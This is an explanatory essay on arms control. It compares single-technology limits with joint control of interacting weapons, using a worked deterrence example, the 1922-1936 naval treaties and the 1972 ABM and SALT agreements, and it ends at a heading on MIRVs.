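# Controlling interacting military technologies together rather than one at a time

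## What arms control limits, and what changes when technologies interact

Arms control is agreed restraint between states, formal or informal, on the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. Most agreements deal with one kind of weapon at a time, such as warships above a certain size, anti-personnel mines, or nuclear missiles of a certain range. Critics argue that this approach fails when military technologies affect one another. A missile defence that looks harmless against a large nuclear arsenal looks threatening if its owner can first destroy most of that arsenal on the ground. A state that accepts a limit on one weapon may spend the money on another. Technologies not usually thought of as weapons, such as chips or software, may make several weapons cheaper at once. If the critics are right, the danger can grow even while governments comply with every agreement they have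 signed.

The proposed alternative is joint control, a rule or package of rules that limits several technologies based on what they do together. States have tried this, and some packages held, but others blocked agreements that the parties could have reached one subject at a time.

### What states are trying to achieve

The modern idea of arms control took shape around 1960, when American strategists began to think that two hostile states might usefully agree on measures other than disarmament, the elimination of weapons. The best known of them, the economist Thomas Schelling, observed in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) that even enemies have some interests in common. He gave cooperation between them three aims: making war less likely, limiting it if it comes, and lowering the costs and risks of preparing for it. He thought it unclear whether this would reduce the total level of armament.

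Daase and Kuhn, in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a course text from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, give the same three aims and add that most people rank the first above the others. The aims can also conflict. Spending heavily on better communications and safer deployments makes a false alarm less likely to start a war, but it also makes armed forces more expensive. In extreme cases, arms control may even permit a limited build-up to restore a balance. People often group non-proliferation with arms control, but it limits how many states have a weapon, regardless of how many each one holds.

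An arms control treaty may cap the number of weapons, ban a category outright, restrict qualities such as range or size, or regulate where states may station weapons. Governments may also make political promises with no legal force, or restrain themselves without any negotiation. Some measures remove no weapons. The teletype hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, lowered the risk of a misunderstanding without reducing either side's forces. Restraint on what states do with their forces, rather than on which forces they have, is called behavioural arms control.

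Most of these forms rely on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Satellites photograph missile silos and shipyards, inspectors visit bases, and governments exchange data, including telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Verification strongly influences what treaties cover, because negotiators prefer to limit things that outsiders can count. It also favours separate rules, because launch tubes and tanks each need their own method of counting, and satellites cannot photograph the combined effect of two weapons.

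Counting is harder still for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. An inspector who finds a drone factory, a gene synthesiser or a hall full of computers has to work out what the owner intends to do with it. Daase and Kuhn list AI among the emerging technologies that undermine arms control based on numerical limits.

### Strategic stability, and why it concerns weapons in combination

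Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first and none feels driven into an arms race. Schelling explained the danger of a first strike with the example of a burglar. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed intruder. Both would prefer that the intruder leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and may also suspect that the other suspects him of the same, so either may fire in self-defence. Two nuclear powers face the same problem if whoever launches first can destroy the other's weapons. They avoid it when each has a second-strike force, which is one that could survive an attack and still be used to retaliate.

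Under this way of thinking, a missile on a submarine counts as stabilising because, although it can destroy a city, it is hard to find. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos counts as destabilising, and so does a defence that shoots missiles down, although one is offensive and the other defensive. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, explains that both threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, which gives each side a motive to shoot early in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted the same reasoning in their 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (archived by the American Presidency Project). They agreed to seek forces that could better survive an attack, to remove incentives for a first strike, and to negotiate on the relationship between offensive and defensive arms.

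Stability in this sense is a property of opposing sets of forces, not of any single weapon. This gives advocates of stability a reason to prefer joint control, and Maurer reports that they do tend to distrust partial measures, which they see as missed chances to control the whole military-technical problem. By contrast, he says, people who want disarmament often welcome a narrow treaty as a step towards the next one, while people who want advantage for a state they trust may prefer a rule with a gap where that state is strong. One of a treaty's signatories may therefore have intended what it leaves out, which makes it harder to judge the treaty a failure.

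Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that proponents of strategic stability have never agreed on a definition, and that Schelling himself was of two minds. While writing about how to make the nuclear balance more stable, Schelling also advised President Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis that any nuclear use should aim to frighten the Soviet leadership with the risk of further escalation. More fundamentally, Gavin objects to the history behind the concept. The early strategists believed that military technology had helped cause the war in Europe in 1914 and had left the United States open to surprise attack at Pearl Harbor, but most historians now trace both wars to deliberate political decisions. If that is also true of nuclear powers, limits on weapons, whether set jointly or separately, address a secondary cause of war.

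Several newer technologies put in doubt whether even a handful of a country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. This matters even if, as some theorists argue, a handful of surviving weapons is enough to deter anyone and the exact nuclear balance hardly matters.

### Three ways technologies interact

Two technologies interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This can happen in at least three ways, and each circumvents a rule covering only one technology differently.

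One technology may multiply the effect of another. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe a combination of wide-area sensors, AI that processes the sensor data, and conventional missiles precise enough to hit the targets it finds. A mobile nuclear launcher survives by moving. Sensors alone would not endanger it much, because they collect more images than analysts can read before it moves again. A precise missile alone would not either, because it needs the launcher's location. Together, they could threaten weapons that a state relies on for retaliation, and because they use no nuclear warheads, they would not break a treaty that counts only those. Klare (2018), in *The Challenges of Emerging Technologies*, raised a similar worry about undersea drones that hunt missile submarines. He quoted Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary,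 who thought the interaction of new military technologies "not subject to confident calculation or control".

When technologies multiply each other's effects, making one nearly useless also removes most of the combined effect. Trinkunas and Lin note that a defender might feed false data to the sensors or corrupt the AI's training data, and a would-be attacker who suspects this can no longer count on a successful first strike. They and the other contributors to the journal issue they introduce still expect the harmful effects to dominate in the short to medium term.

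Expert opinion points the same way, though less directly. For *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked 30 specialists 54 questions about the good and bad effects of each of twelve emerging technologies. An algorithm used the roughly 8,000 answers to group the technologies into five clusters with similar effects. The paper concludes that the effects would be mostly negative and would arrive at the same time. Because the respondents judged each technology separately, the survey is good evidence that several problems are coming at once. It is weaker evidence that the technologies make each other worse, and the case for joint control depends on that interaction.

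A second kind of interaction is replacement. When states limit one weapon, they tend to shift effort to another they have not limited, which is called displacement. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so it did not limit ship-based missiles of the same range. Displacement can also occur without a treaty. Trinkunas and Lin observe that when Washington slowed its deliveries of advanced weapons to Ukraine for fear of Russian nuclear use, the Ukrainians built their own cruise missiles and heavy drones as substitutes for American long-range strike weapons.

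Whether displacement does harm depends on which weapons a state turns to instead. If a limit on large land-based missiles pushes a state towards submarines, those who value strategic stability will welcome the shift, because submarines are much harder for an enemy to target. Displacement is worrying when the substitute is harder to verify than the weapon it replaces, or more tempting to use first.

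In the third kind, one technology supplies another or makes it cheaper. This happens most where once separate fields, such as biology, computing and robotics, converge so that advances in one speed up another. In *Technology convergence*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts AI, robotics, 3D printing, nanotechnology and biotechnology among these fields, and studies how they interact with older weapons as well as with one another.

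Codebreaking provides a current example. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards are not affected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a discovery affecting algorithms in current use was new and valid.

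Rules on finished weapons address this kind of interaction late, if at all, because by the time there is a cyber weapon to limit, the knowledge that made it cheap to build already exists and may have spread. Some proposals therefore aim to control an input that several technologies need, such as advanced chips. However, these rules also apply to everyone who uses that input for peaceful purposes.

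### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a state has 1,000 nuclear warheads. Its deterrent holds as long as at least 50 of them would reach their targets after an enemy attack.

Its rival could build a strike force able to destroy 90% of those warheads in a surprise attack. With no missile defence, the remaining 100 would all arrive, which is twice what the state needs. If the rival instead built a missile defence able to stop 100 warheads, 900 would get through. Someone who examined either project alone would conclude that the deterrent is safe. But if the rival built both, the defence would stop the 100 warheads that survived the strike, and none would arrive.

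The calculation behind this is

arriving warheads = N × s − D

where N is the number of warheads, s the share that survives a first strike, and D the number that the defence intercepts. (If D is larger than N × s, the answer is zero.) For the strike force alone, 1,000 × 0.1 − 0 = 100. For the defence alone, 1,000 × 1 − 100 = 900. For both, 1,000 × 0.1 − 100 = 0.

The strike and the defence interact because the strike makes the defence matter more. The defence can stop 100 warheads, which is a tenth of the full arsenal but all that remains after the strike destroys 900. The losses themselves simply add up.

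The same effect appears in the number of warheads the state would need to compensate. To keep 50 warheads arriving, it needs N = (50 + D) / s, where D is the number of interceptors the rival has and s is the fraction of the state's warheads that survive. For each additional interceptor, the state must add one warhead if all its warheads survive, and ten if only a tenth do. Against both projects together it would need 1,500 warheads, 500 more than it has, and the rival would then face those 500 new warheads. In this case the two technologies multiply each other's effects, and the result is an arms race.

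Suppose diplomats try to prevent this with two separate treaties, each written to protect the 50 warheads. Negotiators who considered only strike forces could let s fall to 0.05, which would leave 50 survivors. Negotiators who considered only defences could allow 950 interceptions, which would let 50 warheads through. The rival's two projects, with s = 0.1 and D = 100, would comply with both treaties, yet the defences could intercept all 100 warheads that survived the strike.

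A joint rule would set the limits against each other. The requirement that N × s − D be at least 50 becomes, for 1,000 warheads, a ceiling on D of 1,000 × s − 50:

| Share surviving a first strike (s) | Warheads surviving | Most the defence may stop (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 850 |

If the rival's strike force leaves s = 0.1, its defence may stop at most 50 warheads. If the rival limits its strike force enough for s to be 0.2, its defence may stop up to 150.

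Separate treaties can also do this if their drafters work out the limits together. One treaty that keeps s at 0.2 or more and another that keeps D at 150 or less guarantee that at least 50 warheads arrive. The 1972 American and Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences were somewhat similar. The parties lose some flexibility, because this pair of treaties also forbids harmless arrangements, such as a defence that stops 400 warheads facing an arsenal of which 90% would survive. The critics' case is therefore against limits that negotiators set without considering how they interact, and a long list of single-weapon treaties does not prove that negotiators set them that way.

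The main difficulty is that nobody can inspect s. It depends on how accurate the rival's missiles are, how many it aims at each target, how good its sensors are and whether the state's launchers moved that morning. Negotiators can only limit proxies for it, such as the number of missiles or of warheads on each. The two governments will also estimate s differently, and a cautious state will assume that few of its own warheads would survive. Better software that finds more of the launchers can also lower s without anyone building a missile, and a ceiling on D that was safe at signing would then no longer be safe.

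Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, calls for closer study of how emerging technologies interact, but she also stresses that people's judgements about the battlefield impact of new technologies have not been especially accurate, and that a conclusion that holds today may not hold tomorrow. Trinkunas and Lin make a related point about the war in Ukraine, where advanced missiles and cyberweapons performed differently from prewar predictions. A joint rule for interacting technologies depends on predictions of this kind, whereas a cap on launchers depends mainly on counting them, which states know how to do. This is a solid argument for separate rules, and critics who want to replace them have to answer it.

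Joint control also has a diplomatic drawback. It usually involves linkage, which makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Linkage gives negotiators more to trade, since they can exchange a concession on defences for one on missiles, but a dispute over one item can hold up all the others.

### Four questions for each case

The claim that separate rules fail is easy to illustrate with invented numbers but harder to establish from history, because treaties also collapse when governments cheat, fall out or change their minds. The cases that can test it run from the naval treaties of 1922 to current proposals for a single framework covering all converging technologies.

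What interacted? Unless one technology multiplied, replaced or supplied another, the case has no bearing on the claim, however badly the agreement ended.

It matters what the rules covered, what they left out, and whether the negotiators overlooked the gap or left it open on purpose.

If the claim is right, the gap then led to growing danger while the parties kept the rules. If they broke the rules, or if the gap remained but added little danger, the case does not support the claim and may count against it.

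It also matters whether joint control was possible at the time, given what the parties could verify and would accept, because a joint rule that no government would have signed is a poor standard for judging the separate rules they signed.

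## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: limits set one class of ship at a time

In 1921 the United States invited the other main victors of the First World War, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, to Washington to discuss limits on their navies. The war had left all of them with more warships than they needed in peacetime, and Congress wanted to spend less. The treaties that followed are a clear early example of controlling military technologies one at a time. The five governments set totals for battleships and aircraft carriers in 1922, and three of them set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930.

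The naval treaties began with the battleship, even though the First World War had already cast doubt on its usefulness. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, notes that the great battle fleets were useless against German submarines, which brought the Allies close to defeat.

### What the Washington Treaty covered

The treaty's text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gives each country one total for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and another for carriers:

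| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | no total |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | no total |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | no total |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no total |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no total |

Tonnages here are in "standard" tons, the weight of a ship with its crew, guns and ammunition aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre above 16 inches.

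Navies used cruisers, which were mid-sized warships, to scout and to protect or raid merchant shipping. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could build.

The negotiators knew about this gap. The United States had tried and failed to extend the capital-ship ratio to other classes. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, its representative declared that the ratios did not reflect the powers' maritime interests and could not apply to any other class of ship. Britain gained from the French refusal. According to a book passage on the website Weapons and Warfare, the Royal Navy thought it needed seventy cruisers to police the empire, and the treaty left it free to have them.

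One article, however, linked limits on bases to limits on fleets. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. A fleet far from home depends on docks and stores, so the freeze made the larger American and British navies less of a threat in Japanese waters. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also reasoned that a treaty limiting Japan would force the Americans to cut their fleet too.

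The drafters expected technology to change, so they required the United States to call a conference after eight years to consider how to respond to new inventions.

### Where the building went

The cruiser totals below come from a July 1924 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The building figures come from Hansard (1925), the record of debates in the British Parliament. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the navy, gave them to Parliament in April 1925, and they cover ships laid down, or begun, after November 1918.

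| | Cruisers in 1914 | Cruisers in 1924 | Cruisers laid down | Destroyers laid down | Submarines laid down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 115 | 48 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| United States | 32 | 29 | 10 | 94 | 33 |
| Japan | 20 | 28 | 19 | 54 | 45 |
| France | – | – | 5 | 24 | 23 |
| Italy | – | – | 2 | 21 | 4 |

Japan, held to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, started cruisers at about the same rate after the treaty as before. Bridgeman's figures appear to show it moving its effort into cruisers and submarines, but they combine the years before and after the treaty. Papers Past's *Naval Power*, a press count from May 1924, lists eight Japanese cruisers begun since January 1922, with three more on the way, and none by Britain or the United States. So all or nearly all of the ten American cruisers, and eight to eleven of Japan's nineteen, date from before the treaty.

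The ships did get larger. The Japanese cruisers of 1922 weighed 5,570 tons or less, those begun in 1923 weighed 7,500, and the one begun in January 1924 weighed 10,000, the treaty's limit, which had become the standard design.

Other navies followed. In March 1925, Bridgeman told Parliament that France had five cruisers under construction and four planned, and that Congress had funded two of a programme of eight (Hansard, 1925). In December 1926, an American congressman introduced a bill for ten more, all of the 10,000-ton type, at a cost of $140 million. According to Papers Past's *The American Navy*, President Coolidge had become convinced that Britain and Japan were building and that the United States was slipping to third or fourth place.

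Pen & Sword's summary of its book *Warships After London* says France and Japan used the unlimited classes to make up for their inferiority in battleships, which is displacement in the strict sense. The building dates support this better for the size of Japan's cruisers than for their number.

### Geneva and London

Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to extend the ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not take part, as Time reported when the conference opened, and the three remaining navies could not agree on cruisers.

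The dispute was mostly about tonnage. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), the Americans wanted a total limit of around 250,000 tons, which suited the ships they planned to buy. The British wanted seventy cruisers and could not afford them at 10,000 tons each, so they proposed a separate class of light cruisers with 6-inch guns and a limit of 7,500 tons per ship. Seventy ships of that size would total 525,000 tons, as much as Britain's entire battleship allowance. The American limit would have allowed 33. The conference closed in August without a treaty, and Hall calls 1927 the low point in relations between the two countries. In February 1929 Coolidge signed a bill to fund more American cruisers.

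At London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan settled the matter by adopting the British idea of two kinds of cruiser, which they told apart by gun size. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the totals for the end of 1936:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, guns over 6.1 inches (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
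| Maximum number of heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Light cruisers, guns of 6.1 inches or less (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Britain's two cruiser limits totaled 339,000 tons, far below the 525,000 tons that seventy 7,500-ton ships would have required. Japan got about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and the same tonnage in submarines.

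The London Treaty also let the parties move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to a tenth of the receiving class's total. The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers in return for 15,166 tons of light cruisers each, which amounted to an agreed exchange rate between the two classes. The treaty also closed a loophole in the Washington Treaty, which had counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it weighed more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the carrier total. The new definition covered carriers of any size.

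By now the system covered five classes of ship. This had taken two treaties and a failed conference, whereas the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited five kinds of weapon at once. France and Italy stayed out of the new totals, so the other three powers added an escape clause that let any of them build more if an outsider's construction threatened its security.

### Several inventions under one ceiling

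Germany was not a party to these treaties. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had cut its navy to six old battleships, and Article 190, in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, limited their replacements to 10,000 tons each. The article did not limit guns, although another gave the victors a say over armament. The victors assumed that a ship of that weight could only be a slow vessel for coastal defence.

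In 1929 the German navy laid down the *Deutschland*, with six 11-inch guns, a designed speed of 26 knots and enough range to raid shipping across the Atlantic. Two sister ships followed, the *Admiral Scheer* and the *Admiral Graf Spee*, and the British called all three pocket battleships.

An article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1929) estimated the sources of the spare weight. The designers accepted a speed of 26 knots, compared with about 35 for the fastest cruisers, which halved the engine power and freed about 1,000 tons. Welding instead of using rivets and heavy castings could save another 800 tons. Stronger steel and finer calculation might save 500 or 600 more, at considerable cost. These savings total at least 2,300 tons, nearly a quarter of the permitted weight.

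The diesel engines saved less weight than their reputation suggests. The article estimated that the complete machinery weighed about 34 pounds per horsepower, the same as the steam plant in an American light cruiser. But a diesel burned little more than half as much oil as a steam plant for the same power. Rico's *Panzerschiff Deutschland* gives the ship's range as 17,400 nautical miles at 13 knots.

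The *Deutschland* could outgun any cruiser and outrun most battleships. Under the Washington rules, any ship with guns above 8 inches counted as a capital ship, so a signatory that copied the design would have had to include the ship in its battleship total. Germany was bound only by the Versailles limit on weight, which did not control how designers traded off speed, guns, armour and range.

The article expressed no alarm about the ship, calling it an interesting engineering experiment. It raised doubts about the reliability of the light diesels and estimated that the ship would cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser. Navies free to build larger ships could get more for their money from other designs. On this view, the limit still allowed a powerful ship but made it very expensive.

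The ships also broke the limit, although a contemporary report in Utah Digital Newspapers said that Germany had not exceeded it "by a hair's breadth". Even without fuel, the *Deutschland* weighed about 10,600 tons (6% over), the *Admiral Scheer* 11,550 (16% over) and the *Admiral Graf Spee* 12,340 (23% over). Rico gives a higher figure for the *Deutschland*, 11,900 metric tons, or about 17% over. The *Graf Spee*'s excess of 2,340 tons is about as large as all the savings in the 1929 estimate. Ingenuity made much of the first ship's design possible, but the third depended as much on cheating, so the class is weaker evidence against single-number limits than it first appears.

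Germany offered to stop work on the first ship if it could join the Washington system with an allowance of 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France would not reopen the Versailles terms.

### Why the system ended

In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving both treaties, and their limits on ships lapsed at the end of 1936. It also walked out of the London conference held to negotiate their replacement. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 that limited the size and guns of each type of ship but not the total size of each navy. Two years later they concluded that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and raised their own limit to 45,000.

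Hall writes that the breakdown showed the vulnerability of a system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive", a lesson that critics of one-at-a-time control would also draw. The State Department's account emphasizes a political cause, Japan's dissatisfaction with the 5:3 ratio. A 2017 analysis by the risk consultancy RANE combines both explanations. It argues that advances in submarines, carriers and cruisers quickly made the Washington terms out of date, and that the growing ambitions of Japan and Italy undermined later attempts to repair them.

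The timing suggests that the treaty system failed because of politics rather than gaps in its coverage. The system survived the years from 1922 to 1930, when the gaps were widest. Japan gave notice of withdrawal four years after the London Treaty had closed most of them, and it objected to the ratio, which had applied to battleships from the start. Wider coverage may even have weakened the system, since each newly limited class brought another ratio to resent. *Warships After London* describes the 1930 treaty as particularly controversial in Japan.

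The geographical half of Hall's judgement is better supported. The 1930 totals bound only three navies, while Britain also had to watch France, Italy and, before long, Germany. In 1935 Britain made a separate agreement that let Germany build up to 35% of British tonnage, well beyond what Versailles allowed. Leaving out cruisers was expensive and caused the quarrel at Geneva between Britain and the United States, but neither country caused the system to collapse.

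The treaties did much to limit battleships. The Washington Treaty listed 68 American, British and Japanese capital ships for immediate disposal, 23 of them unfinished or only planned, and Japan gave up eight more that it had not begun. Each country could convert two of the listed ships into carriers. In 1930 the three agreed to remove another nine, which left the United States and Britain with 15 each and Japan with 9. They laid down no new battleships until the treaties expired, apart from two that the Washington Treaty allowed Britain. According to Hall, the treaties also had the unplanned benefit of letting Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction.

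Battleships were easy to limit. The blog post Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *Arms Control is Getting Harder* points out that nobody could hide a 30,000-ton ship, and that anyone could estimate its power from its dimensions and guns. The Washington Treaty therefore had no inspections, but it required the parties to tell one another the length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) of each new capital ship. Germany later made similar declarations to Britain. A German navy memo of February 1938, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, shows that the battleship *Scharnhorst* weighed 31,300 tons, although Germany had declared 26,000, and that the navy had understated its draught by about a metre.

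## The 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences

When the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, both already accepted that long-range missiles and the defences against them belonged in the same negotiation. The naval powers, by contrast, had begun with battleships and taken eight years to agree on cruisers and submarines. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two linked agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences indefinitely, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. Neither limited how many warheads an offensive missile could carry.

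### Why defences led to more missiles

In the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued that peace depended on each side having a second-strike force certain to destroy the other's society. If one side built a defence against that force, the other would respond with more missiles and warheads. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, opponents of missile defence also expected this response to cost much less than the defence.

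McNamara's own answer to a Soviet defence was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. Earlier American plans relied on decoys and chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse radar), but nobody could be sure that these would fool the defenders. Real warheads would use up interceptors without any deception. If each interceptor stops one warhead, a missile with ten warheads uses up ten.

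The United States began its MIRV programme before the Soviet Union had much of a missile defence to overwhelm. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts that President Johnson approved MIRVs in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet defences and partly as a cheap way to add firepower. The Soviet Union had paraded a large interceptor through Moscow in 1964, but it did not start building the defences around the city until 1966.

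Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever had a defence that could stop a large attack by the other. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognised that an attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors. The American system, Safeguard, was meant mainly to protect missile silos, and it survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a White House staff estimate from January 1971 that four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence, in the worst case forecast for 1979. Later that year Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He wanted them partly to press the Soviets to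 negotiate.

The two governments swapped positions on whether to link limits on missile defences to limits on offensive missiles. In 1967 Johnson proposed limits on defences, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that the talks should cover offensive missiles too. By mid-1970 Moscow was offering a separate agreement on defences, and Kissinger refused because he thought Washington would lose its means of restraining the Soviet missile build-up. Talks on a comprehensive agreement had stalled, partly over whether to count American nuclear forces based in Europe. In May 1971 the two sides settled on a lasting agreement on defences together with temporary limits on offensive missiles. Linkage had delayed a deal on defences by about a year, but it produced limits on missiles that Moscow had wanted to put off.

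The 1972 agreements kept limits on offensive missiles linked to limits on missile defences. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles could take effect only when the ABM Treaty did. On 9 May 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, formally stated that if the two sides did not agree on more complete offensive limits within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty.

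### What the agreements limited

The ABM Treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*) forbade each country to defend its national territory against strategic missiles or to build a base for such a defence. This was an effects-based limit, since it ruled out an outcome regardless of the equipment used. The treaty allowed two exceptions, one site around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers. An accompanying statement ruled out interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

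Several articles closed off ways around the main ban. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. They could not give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, which mattered because the Soviet Union had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over the interior. According to the State Department's analysis of the treaty, even a radar built for another purpose could break the rules if it provided the base for a nationwide defence. The treaty thus controlled interceptors, anti-aircraft missiles and radars together, based on what they could do in combination.

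Neither country used its full allowance. The *Protocol to the Treaty* (1974), published by the Federation of American Scientists, reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept its silo defences at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which have been inactive since 1976.

The offensive limits were looser. The text and protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) give no number for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The parties simply agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for them after 1 July 1972. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) supplies the figures for ICBMs at the time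 of signing, and the Soviet one is an American estimate. The submarine figures come from the protocol:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

The Defense Department's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, gives the American submarine ceiling as 744 launchers, but the protocol says 710.

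To exceed its starting number of submarine missile launchers, a country had to destroy one older launcher for each new one. If the United States had used its full allowance, it would have replaced 54 old ICBMs with 54 submarine missiles, and its total would have stayed at 1,710. The rule steered replacements towards submarines, which is a stabilising form of displacement.

Washington accepted fewer launchers because it was ahead in other ways. The agreement left out bombers and American nuclear weapons based near the Soviet Union, and the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States had a significant advantage in both. American missiles were also more accurate, and the United States already had MIRVs.

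The negotiators limited silos and submarines because each side could count them by satellite. They also tried to restrain the size of missiles by agreeing that silos would not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent. Neither side could convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition of "heavy". The agreement did not cover mobile ICBMs. Article IV expressly allowed modernisation and replacement, which included replacing a single-warhead missile with one that carried several.

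### How warheads multiplied under a launcher freeze

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to explain why the agreement did not leave the United States behind. According to Kieninger, Haig counted about 5,900 warheads for the 1,710 American missile launchers and about 3,700 for the larger Soviet force, or roughly 3.5 warheads per American launcher and 1.6 per Soviet one. The American advantage in warheads would last only until the Soviet Union had MIRVs of its own.

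The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Smith headed, had already forecast in 1969 that the Soviets would be able to put eight warheads on their largest missile, the SS-9, by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would still count as 400 launchers under the Interim Agreement, but they would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American ICBM silo.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. At that pace it would have added about 4,000 by 1982. Added to Haig's figure, that makes roughly 7,700 Soviet missile warheads, twice the 1972 number, without any breach of a launcher limit. Some American intelligence projections were much higher, with as many as 14,000 warheads on ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear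 Age* (2016) that MIRVs eventually pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

MIRVs also shifted the advantage towards whichever side struck first. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500. With three, it could target all 1,000 silos with about 670 missiles and have 330 left. In the earlier worked example, the ABM Treaty capped the number of warheads a defence could stop, but MIRVs could lower the share of missiles that survived a first strike.

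American officials disagreed about how dangerous the gap in the agreement was in practice. The Pentagon's civilian leaders feared that a few hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the American missiles in silos. In 1972, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such an attack would be extremely difficult or impossible. National Security Council staff added that even if the silos became vulnerable, the missiles on American submarines would still deter an attack. The gap clearly fed an arms race, but it may not have brought either country close to a successful first strike.

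The growth in warheads also counts against part of McNamara's theory. If defences drove the offensive race, strict limits on them should have slowed it, but according to Arms Control Wonk the race "didn't skip a beat". Besides overcoming defences, MIRVs let the United States answer growing Soviet missile numbers without building more missiles, and let both countries aim at more military targets, including each other's silos. The Soviet build-up shows only that limits on defences were not enough to stop the race, though supporters of missile defence cited it in the 1980s as proof that the treaty's premise was false. The race might well have been worse if both countries had built nationwide defences.

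### Why there was no ban on MIRVs

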